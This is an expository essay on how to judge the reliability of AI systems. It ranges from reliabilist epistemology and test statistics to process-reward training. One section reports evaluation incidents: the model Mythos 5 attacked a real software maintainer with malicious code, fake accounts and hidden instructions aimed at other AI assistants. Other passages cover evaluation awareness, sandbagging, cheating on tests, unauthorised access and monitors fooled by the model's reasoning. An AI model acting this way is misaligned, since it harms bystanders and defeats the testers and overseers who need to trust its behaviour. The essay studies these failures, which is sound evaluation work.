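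Durán and Formanek name four sources of reasons to trust a computer simulation. The first is verification and validation, which check that the program correctly solves its equations and that its results match measurements. The second is robustness analysis, which tests whether different models agree. In one study, researchers simulated an influenza epidemic in Italy with two differently built models. The models agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but one had 5 to 10% more of the population infected, which the researchers attributed to its less detailed representation of who meets whom. These results give reason to trust the predicted timing but to be cautious about the predicted size. The other two sources are the history of similar techniques, including their failures, and expert knowledge. Durán and Formanek consider expertise weak evidence by itself, but grant that climate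 scientists must rely on it because they have so little data for validation.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the evidence, which he calls reliability indicators, into three types. The first is technical performance, such as accuracy, error rates and behaviour on new data. The second is scientific practice, meaning whether the system properly uses established concepts and theories and whether people with the right expertise helped build it. The third is social and consists of debate, replication and testing by people outside the project.

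Durán argues that good performance is not enough, and his main example is a neural network that two computer scientists built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photos, of which roughly 1,120 showed people without convictions. By a standard measure, the network had a 0.954 chance of rating a random criminal's photo as more criminal than a random non-criminal's. Durán treats this as being right about 95% of the time, which is slightly different. When the researchers shuffled the labels and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not just memorised the photos. Durán still argues that nobody could justifiably believe its verdicts, because they had no connection to any theory or evidence about the causes of crime.

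That is hard to reconcile with his own definition, on which a reliable algorithm is one that gives true outputs most of the time. If the network stayed as accurate on new people, a reliabilist would have to trust it, even without a theory to explain its success. A better objection is that its success on these photos is poor evidence about new people. Suppose it is right about 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else. Because about two in five of the photos showed criminals, about 92% of the people it flagged would be criminals. In a city where one person in a hundred is a criminal, only 16% of those it flagged would be. The two sets of photos may also have differed in ways that have nothing to do with faces. On this reading, scientific knowledge is valuable because it helps people judge whether a success rate will hold for new cases.

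The social indicator can serve the same purpose. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment using BenevolentAI, a system that searches a graph of known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs. Other scientists warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses. The first team largely accepted the point, and researchers continued studying the drug with a clearer idea of which patients it did not suit.

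### The argument from medicine, and Rudin's reply

Several writers have used similar reasoning to argue against requiring explanations from AI systems. Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), pointed out that medicine already relies on treatments whose mechanism is unknown. Lithium is one, and aspirin was another for decades. He added that medical theories have often misled doctors, as with the heart-rhythm drugs. London concluded that careful evidence of accuracy should count for more than an explanation, and that insisting on explanations could leave patients with worse diagnoses.

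The analogy between drugs and AI systems has limits. A lithium tablet has the same composition in every hospital, whereas a diagnostic system may receive images from a different scanner or change with the next software update. Regulators also know much about how a company makes a drug, even when nobody knows how the drug works. These differences are reasons to test AI systems more often and in more places, but they do not show that an explanation could replace the tests.

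In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan questioned whether interpretability, or being understandable to people, is a worthwhile goal in itself. She argued that the word has no settled meaning and that people want interpretability for other purposes, such as detecting discrimination or deciding whom to believe when a doctor and a machine disagree. There are often more direct ways to achieve these purposes. A hospital worried about discrimination can compare the system's error rates for different groups of patients without looking inside it.

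Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma applied computational reliabilism to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). As Mishra summarises their argument, the usual methods of making a model transparent are necessary but cannot fully overcome its opacity, so they cannot establish that it is trustworthy. One such method is to build a simpler model that imitates the original and that people can read. Mishra welcomes the reliabilist approach but thinks Durán and Jongsma conflate different kinds of opacity and so undervalue some of these methods.

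Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, also distrusts the simpler imitation but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that an imitation cannot be completely faithful, because then nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and a user can't tell which those are. She recommends using a model that people can read in the first place.

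Rudin also denied that this normally means giving up accuracy. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and which can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Florida, a short list of rules did about as well. It predicted a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. A judge can read these rules, notice a mistake in the defendant's record and work out whether it matters. (A defendant may also have a right to reasons however accurate the tool is, but that is a claim about fairness rather than about justified belief.)

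A case Durán himself discusses supports Rudin. Researchers predicting the risks of pneumonia patients found that those with asthma did better than others. The pattern was real, but only because doctors gave asthmatic patients more intensive care. A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to send home could have killed people, and a test on past patients would not have revealed the danger, because the prediction was correct for them. The researchers noticed the problem because a model with readable rules, trained on the same data, had learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk. Durán treats the case as a failure of the social indicator, since doctors did not share the assumptions about care built into the system, but doctors can object to a rule only after somebody has seen it.

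Rudin's argument is strongest for data that fit in a table with meaningful columns, such as age and number of offences. With such data, a developer who wants to use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision should first show that no readable model does as well. For images and language, the best systems are large neural networks, and nobody has a short list of rules that can translate a novel. The choice in those fields is often the one London had in mind, between an opaque system and a less accurate one.

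### Which track record?

Even people who accept that a track record can justify a belief have to decide which track record to use. In this invented example, an AI system diagnoses an 84-year-old woman, and doctors have recorded how often its earlier diagnoses were right.

| Earlier cases | Number | Correct | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, all hospitals | 10,000 | 9,400 | 94% |
| All patients at this hospital | 800 | 704 | 88% |
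| Patients over 80, all hospitals | 1,200 | 1,092 | 91% |
| Patients over 80 at this hospital | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| Patients over 80 at this hospital, on its new scanner | 3 | 3 | 100% |

Her diagnosis belongs to all of these classes, and the system and the patient are the same in every row. Suppose the hospital accepts a diagnosis without a second opinion only when the success rate is at least 90%. The system then passes on its overall record, fails on its record at this hospital, passes for her age group, fails for her age group at this hospital, and passes on the new scanner.

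Any act of forming a belief is an instance of many types of process, some broad and some narrow, and only a type has a success rate. Epistemologists call the difficulty of choosing the right type the generality problem, and Goldman raised it himself in 1979. If the type is so narrow that it has a single instance, its rate is either 0% or 100%, and reliability means only being right on that occasion. If the type is very broad, it lumps together cases that have little in common. Goldman thought people ordinarily classify processes broadly, but admitted he could not say exactly how.

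The narrowest class has only three cases, too few to support any conclusion. But using the largest class would mean ignoring the poor result for patients over 80 at this hospital. If the true rate for those patients were 91%, a result as bad as 28 out of 40 would be very unlikely, though less surprising if somebody had searched through dozens of subgroups to find it. Statistical methods can blend the rates, giving more weight to the larger classes when a small one has little data. Someone still has to choose which features to include, however, since the hospital could also have sorted its patients by blood group or by the day of the week.

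The obvious way to choose is to ask which features could affect the system's performance, and this takes some knowledge of how it works. If the developers trained it on scans from younger patients and on a different make of scanner, the 70% figure deserves to be taken seriously. If they know that the system never receives the patient's blood group, and that blood group leaves no trace on a scan, they can ignore the division by blood group.

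The problem has arisen in practice with IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments. According to Durán, it did well in the United States, although reports suggest that IBM exaggerated its success. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. Agreement with doctors does not prove that a recommendation is right, but the American record clearly did not settle whether a Danish hospital should trust the system. Durán concludes that an algorithm may be reliable only locally, which seems correct but leaves open how large an area or population "locally" covers.

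The generality problem affects anyone who reasons from past success, so it does not favor internalists. A doctor who treats the track record as evidence still has to choose a row of the same table. The problem is worse for reliabilists because they make success rates the whole basis of justification.

### The user and the stakes

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object that computational reliabilism assesses the reliability of the wrong process. A person forms a belief from the computer's output, so the process that has to be reliable includes both the computation and how the person interprets it. Their example is a robot that helps police explore places that may contain a radioactive bomb. If its screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may take this as certain, while a developer who knows the system's weaknesses will look again.

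The difference can be large. Suppose the robot answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A user who accepts every answer has 90 true beliefs. A trained user who spots six of the ten errors but rejects one correct answer has 95. A suspicious user who spots the same six errors but rejects 20 correct answers has 76. The robot's own track record is the same for all three users.

Reliabilists can accept this. Durán (2025) writes in a note to *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* that the process is broader than the algorithm and includes the setting in which people design, use and maintain it. Schmidt and Blatt reply that he does not work out the consequences. One consequence is that a hospital should test its doctors and software together. Another is that a track record earned with expert users does not automatically carry over to beginners.

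Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the required level of reliability rises with the stakes. They use a well-known example in which someone remembers on a Friday that the bank opens on Saturdays and decides to pay in a cheque the next day. If a delay would mean a small fine, most people would say this person knows the bank will be open. If a delay would be disastrous, many would say the person doesn't know until they have checked, although the memory is the same in both cases.

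Philosophers who want to keep knowledge separate from practical concerns answer that stakes may affect what people should do with a belief without affecting how well justified it is. Suppose that wrongly believing a room to be free of radiation would be 500 times as bad as the trouble of a second check, and that a second check always reveals the truth. The officer should then skip the check only if the chance that the all-clear is wrong is below 1 in 500. A robot whose all-clears are right 99% of the time falls well short of that. The officer should check again whether the belief is unjustified or is justified but unsafe to act on. To make this decision, the officer needs to know how often the robot's all-clears are wrong, which can't always be determined from its overall success rate.

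Humphreys argued that a single egregious error can destroy an algorithm's claim to reliability even if it hardly changes the success rate. Durán gives the example of Ariane 5, a rocket that broke up about 37 seconds after its launch in 1996. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4 and had worked there, but the new rocket's horizontal velocity was too large a number for the space the program had set aside, and the calculation failed.

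Durán replies that the right response to a serious error depends on its cause. If the error does not recur when the program runs again in similar conditions, it may have been bad luck. If it does recur, people should work out where the program is still reliable and suspend their trust elsewhere. A face-recognition system that fails when people wear masks may still be reliable for uncovered faces. This advice is sensible, but it helps most when somebody has identified the limits before the failure. Engineers could read the Ariane software, but that did not protect the new rocket because they reused the code without adequately checking that it was suitable.

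### Knowing how a system was built

Those who demand transparency and those who demand only reliability disagree less than they seem to. Computational reliabilism does not require anyone to trace how an algorithm reached a particular output, but many of its indicators of reliability are facts about how people made the algorithm. For example, verification compares the code with the equations it should solve, and expert knowledge includes the reasons for choosing the data and the settings. A reliabilist who used only past results would lack this evidence and would struggle to say which past results were relevant.

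Schmidt and Blatt require part of this knowledge. Most users can't assess a system themselves, so they need independent certifiers. The certifiers need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, which lists the system's main parts, the important design choices, the problems the developers expect and what they have done about them. Without it, certifiers would not know what kinds of error to look for.

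People still disagree about whether anyone must also be able to follow the computation behind an individual result. Schmidt and Blatt think this is unnecessary for the police robot's radiation map. The officer has to know that the developers designed the map for solid sources, so it may mislead in a contaminated laboratory, and that gamma rays can mask other kinds of radiation. An officer who knows this can tell when to distrust a reading without knowing how the software produced it.

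## How much can outcome tests establish on their own?

Most evidence about the reliability of AI systems comes from outcome tests. Testers give a system a set of tasks, check the results and report the share it got right, with no credit for a fluent justification. Once somebody has written the tasks and the answers, a computer can mark thousands of attempts with little further human effort. Testers can also give rival systems the same tasks and compare their scores.

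### The case for validation

In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue that regulators should put less weight on explaining AI systems and more on validation, which means establishing that the outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. One reason they give is that explanations can do harm. They cite research on a "white box paradox", in which an explanation makes people trust a wrong recommendation, and on a halo effect, in which people follow advice without checking it because it comes with an explanation. Validation also works on systems that nobody can explain, usually costs less, and gives regulators a benchmark to enforce.

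They would keep an easily explained but poorly tested system out of high-stakes work, and let its developers refine it in supervised trials. They would allow the use of an opaque system that has passed rigorous tests, subject to independent audits, liability for harm and further testing after release. Putting rigorous testing ahead of ease of explanation seems right, for the reasons London gave about medicine.

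Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel go too far, though, when they write that validation "inherently ensures safety". A test supports a claim about the conditions of the test, and the strength of that claim depends on the number of trials and on how closely real use resembles those conditions. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel also leave open how far anyone can assess validity in systems that keep changing, and they want developers to invest in explanations wherever the cost is reasonable.

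### What a clean record proves

A system that gets through *n* trials without a failure might have a true failure rate of zero, or one low enough that the testers missed it by luck. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual 5% standard, the largest plausible failure rate is the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

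If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 3/*n*, a bound statisticians call the rule of three. It holds because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
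| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

An upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate is good enough for a program that suggests email replies but too high for one that can delete a company's records, especially since AI companies have hundreds of millions of users. The true rate may be much lower than the bound. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would have raised the bound to about 0.16%.

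The rule assumes independent trials, but trials of AI systems often aren't independent. Testers may get their 3,000 trials by running 100 scenarios 30 times each. If a model always does the same thing in the same scenario, they have 100 trials' worth of evidence and a bound of 3%. Failures in use can also cluster. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so if a bank changes the layout of its forms, all the copies may start misreading them on the same day.

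Another assumption is that the cases in use come from the same distribution as the test cases. Users bring tasks the testers never thought of, developers change the model and the tools around it, and attackers search for inputs that make the system fail. A failure that occurs once in a million ordinary requests may occur in every request from someone who has discovered how to cause it.

The rule also depends on the grader detecting every failure. If the grader detects only half, 3,000 trials with no detected failures bound the failure rate at 0.2% rather than 0.1%.

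These conditions affect how to read a clean result. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed case of research sabotage in the four models tested at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. That is reassuring about situations like those it tested, but how far the result applies beyond them is a matter of judgment.

### The pneumonia model

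A system can also pass a large, well-run test for a reason that makes it dangerous to use. The standard example, which Durán discusses, is a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the case. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network did best. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it rated the first as the higher risk about 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The researchers still preferred the simpler method for real patients, because they feared that the network had also learned to rate patients with asthma as low risk, along with other misleading patterns that nobody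 had spotted.

The rule improved the predictions because it was true of the records, in which asthmatic patients had usually received intensive care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of them died with this care and 15% would have died at home. A model that predicted 5% would match the records exactly. If a hospital used the prediction to send 1,000 such patients home, 150 would die instead of 50.

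Another 100,000 old records would only have made the 5% estimate more precise. The hospital needed to know the risk *without* intensive care, and the records contained few asthmatic patients who had gone without it. A different outcome test, a randomised trial that let the model decide who went home, could have revealed the danger, but only through extra deaths. Reading the rule revealed it without harming any patients.

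The 2015 paper presented a readable model that was about as accurate as the best opaque ones. The model had again learned the asthma pattern, along with similar ones for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, but doctors could correct these patterns in the model before using it.

### Scores that hide ability and scores that flatter conduct

Completing a task shows that a system can do it, but failing doesn't show that it can't, because the testers may have given it too little time, the wrong tools or a confusing instruction. Testers usually cap the computation an AI agent may use, for example, and UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that raising the cap changes the measured capability and the apparent pace of progress. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

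Setting an upper limit on a model's ability is harder than setting a lower one. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to set an upper limit for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June, using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR could not set an upper limit with these tasks and said it would need more hard ones.

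The asymmetry is reversed when testers want to know how a model will behave. One attack proves that the model will attack in some circumstances, but a thousand harmless runs don't establish what it would do in others. The most likely reason for a model to behave differently in tests and in real use is evaluation awareness, which means the model recognises that it is being tested. If it behaves well only when it recognises a test, its good score predicts little about its behaviour elsewhere. A model can do this without planning to deceive anyone, since training may have rewarded caution mostly in situations that looked like tests. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

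The rule of three shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests and never misbehaves in those. Only the other (1 − *a*)*n* trials show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, so the bound on its failure rate in that case rises from 3/*n* to 3/((1 − *a*)*n*). If the model recognises 90% of the tests, 3,000 clean trials bound that rate at 1% instead of 0.1%. If it recognises all of them, clean trials set no bound, however many there are.

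A related kind of awareness can lead testers to overestimate how often a model would cause harm in real use. A model that treats its surroundings as simulated may do things that it would not do to real people.

### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

In July 2026, UK AISI gave several models a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the player breaks into a simulated network to retrieve a protected piece of data. The testers had deliberately left internet access on. In the worst run, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The attack did no real harm. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 runs out of 122 in which a model took unsanctioned action on the live internet, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment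 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among Mythos 5's 43. A score based on whether the model retrieved the data would not have revealed the attack. AISI discovered the incident because its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems.

During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. AISI therefore investigated whether the model had attacked because it took them for simulated people. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) summarises the results, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

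When the record of an agent's work on a long task grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers produced such a summary for the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the evaluation, and that the model was on the real internet. They let the model continue the task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the responses so that nothing reached the real internet. Separately, they gave the model each edited summary and asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

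After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it kept attacking in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 edits. A section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 runs.

The model's answers to the direct questions suggested that it would show restraint, but it did not do so in any of the runs with 16 edits. Behaviour was the better evidence here, as defenders of outcome evaluation would expect. Five of the six other models in this part of the study showed the same gap between answers and behaviour, but the result depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models, including Mythos 5.

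Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's training for good conduct may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the information about training needed to test this. A simpler possible explanation is that a direct question draws attention to the maintainer's interests, while nothing in the task does. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

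The replays were simulated, so a model that attacked in them might have detected the simulation. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this part for that reason. But the original attack took place on the real internet, against a real person, and the researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's output describes its surroundings as simulated.

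Such statements also deserve little trust by themselves. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but plenty of human programmers keep such files too. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument that models made when asked whether the maintainer was real. All of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive is finishing the task.

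### What reading the transcripts adds

Behaviour was the better guide to what Mythos 5 would do next, but counting good and bad runs doesn't show why a model held back. To find out, evaluators read the transcript, which is the full record of a run, including the model's actions and any visible reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues did this in a second experiment, which put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

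| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason in the transcripts for not going through with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
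| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 are equally safe if judged only by outcomes, but their transcripts suggest that GPT-5.5 is less safe. Opus 5.5's stated reason for not attacking was mostly the one we would hope for. GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested attacks, then mostly stopped when it met or expected an obstacle. Some of those runs might become attacks with an easier target or a more capable successor.

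The transcripts also give reason to doubt the good scores. Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, although it identified the purpose in 45% of cases when the researchers asked afterwards. Anthropic's later models, which attacked far less, suspected such a test much more often. The researchers could not tell whether these models had become better behaved or better at recognising the test.

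Reading transcripts can change scores, most often by exposing cheating, as when a model looks up the answer or tampers with the program that checks it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a larger exercise covering AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's digest of it, *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating. If agents passed half of such tasks, disallowing those successes would cut their score from 50% to 42%. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

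Reviewers can still miss incidents if they fail to collect the relevant transcripts. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had a model review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no other incidents as serious. Persuasive reasoning in a transcript can also mislead whoever reads it. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's conclusion that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of those incidents, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified.

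### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

To show that its models are safe, a developer has to combine all these kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, did this for misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. It argued, among other things, that Anthropic's models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent some of the harm. One limitation it listed was that evaluation awareness might be more common than Anthropic believed.

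In October, METR published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

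The review thus accepts the conclusion about risk but rejects much of the support offered for it. An argument from limited capabilities is easier to test than one from good intentions, because a model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan doesn't pose that danger, whether or not it recognises a test. The argument still depends on evidence that the model isn't hiding what it can do, and it weakens as models improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already relied partly on limited capabilities in agreeing with Anthropic about Claude Opus 4. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

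## Does rewarding good steps work better than rewarding right answers?

Developers who train a model to reason can reward its answers, its steps or both. Early experiments suggested that supervising steps led to sounder reasoning, but the Chinese company DeepSeek later built a leading reasoning model by rewarding little except right answers.

### Two rewards and the credit-assignment problem

Suppose a model solves a problem in *H* steps. Let *s*ₜ be the problem plus everything the model has written before step *t*, and let *a*ₜ be step *t* itself. An outcome reward is one number for the whole solution, usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. A process reward is a separate number for each step, *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), which depends on the step and what came before it. These rewards usually come from a process reward model, a second model that estimates the probability that each step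 is correct.

Two solutions to the same problem can earn the same outcome reward and very different process scores.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Outcome reward | Product of step scores | Lowest step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Solution B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

If each score is the chance that a step is correct given that the earlier ones were, the product is the chance that the whole solution is correct. The product penalizes long solutions. Twenty steps that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.36, which is lower than solution B's. Taking the lowest score avoids this, but treats a solution with one doubtful step the same as a solution with ten.

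Process rewards are attractive mainly because they address the credit-assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which steps deserve credit or blame for a result. A wrong answer after ten steps doesn't show which step was wrong, so an algorithm that uses only the outcome makes all ten less likely, including any good ones. Good steps appear more often in successful solutions, so these errors average out over time, but the model may need a great many attempts.

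If training rewards only right answers, a model may learn nothing from hard problems. In GRPO, a common training algorithm, the model writes a group of solutions to the same problem. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and uses the result to make every token of that solution more or less likely. If 4 of 16 solutions are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. When the model solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance that all 16 attempts fail is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. At a 1% success rate, it is 85%. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that after one pass through the training data, a model with 7 billion weights still failed every attempt on 39% of problems in one mathematics dataset and 78% in a harder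 one.

### Two early experiments

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made the first comprehensive comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They used grade-school word problems and a model with 70 billion weights. For the outcome-based method, they showed the model five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each training problem, trained it on the solutions with the right final answer, and repeated the cycle. For the process-based method, they trained the model to imitate full solutions written by people. Each model then wrote 96 solutions to each test problem and gave its most common answer.

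The outcome-trained model got 23.5% of final answers wrong and the process-trained model 22.3%. Human raters then checked the reasoning behind a sample of right answers and found at least one faulty step in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's solutions, against 11.4% of the process-trained model's. One outcome-trained solution correctly doubled a day's supply of face masks to cover two days, but the reason it gave was that "there are 2 days in a day". The raters often disagreed about what counted as a fault, so these percentages are rough. The rates were 7.9% and 4.8% for faults that both raters marked, and 31.7% and 18.0% for faults that at least one marked.

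Imitating a good solution is different from earning a reward for each good step, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step rewards. In another experiment that comes closer, the same researchers took the imitation-trained model and continued training it with one of two learned scorers. One scorer had learned partly from 9,856 human labels on individual steps, and the other only from whether final answers were right. The model trained with the step scorer got 12.9% of answers wrong and had faulty reasoning behind 3.8% of the right ones, compared with 12.7% and 3.4% for the model trained with the outcome scorer.

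The tie apparently arose because the outcome scorer had learned to judge steps. On partial solutions, it agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the scorer than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer.

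Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for process supervision in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They used a version of GPT-4, harder mathematics and far more labels. People marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral and usually stopped at the first error. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers mostly chose to label solutions with a wrong final answer but a high score from their best scorer so far, since the scorer must have missed a mistake in each.

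"Let's Verify Step by Step" tested a process scorer, which rates each step of a solution, by having a model write many solutions to each of 500 competition problems and letting the scorer pick one. Its picks were right 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, its picks were right 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for an outcome scorer, which is trained only on whether final answers are right, and 61.3% for a majority vote.

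The two large scorers had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer test with smaller ones. They used the large process scorer in place of human labellers and trained the small scorers on identical solutions, labelled either step by step or as a whole. The scorers trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. The trend also suggested that a few step labels work about as well as many outcome labels, and that step labels outperform outcome labels as their number grows. That would reconcile these results with those of Uesato and colleagues, who had relatively few step labels.

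However, Lightman and colleagues used their scorers only to choose between finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. This limits the damage from a blind spot in a scorer, because the model wrote its solutions without regard to the scorer. A model that trains against the same scorer for thousands of rounds can learn to exploit the blind spot.

### Replacing the human labellers

Human step labels are slow and expensive, especially for advanced mathematics. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes how researchers replaced them with automatic estimates in methods such as Math-Shepherd. The software takes a solution up to a given step, has a model complete it several times, and scores the step by the share of completions that reach the right answer. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) uses eight completions per step. If six succeed after the second step and one succeeds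 after the third, the scores are 0.75 and 0.125, and the third step was probably a mistake. Labeling a ten-step solution this way takes 80 completions and no human input beyond the answer key.

These labels estimate how likely a particular model is to succeed from a given step, whereas human labels judge whether the step is correct. A false step can score well because a capable model may notice the mistake and recover, while a sound first step towards a difficult proof can score badly. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ProcessBench, a test in which a scorer must find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there isn't one. Of two scorers built on the same kind of model, the one trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5 out of 100 and the one trained with Math-Shepherd's automatic method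 scored 28.9.

Another pitfall is how the training algorithm uses the estimates. In this invented example, a model starts with a 50% chance of solving a problem, and the table gives its chance after each step.

| | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Sum of chances | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in a wrong answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| Ends in a right answer | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.7 | +0.5 |

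Adding up the chance of success at each step gives the wrong solution a higher total, because it spent longer in promising positions. Adding up the changes in that chance favors the right solution, because the changes always sum to the final result minus the starting chance, which is the same for every solution to the problem. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved a general version of this in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* If the step reward is the change in expected success (the "advantage"), the best policy is the same as under the outcome reward, but if it is the expected success itself, training can settle on a clearly worse policy.

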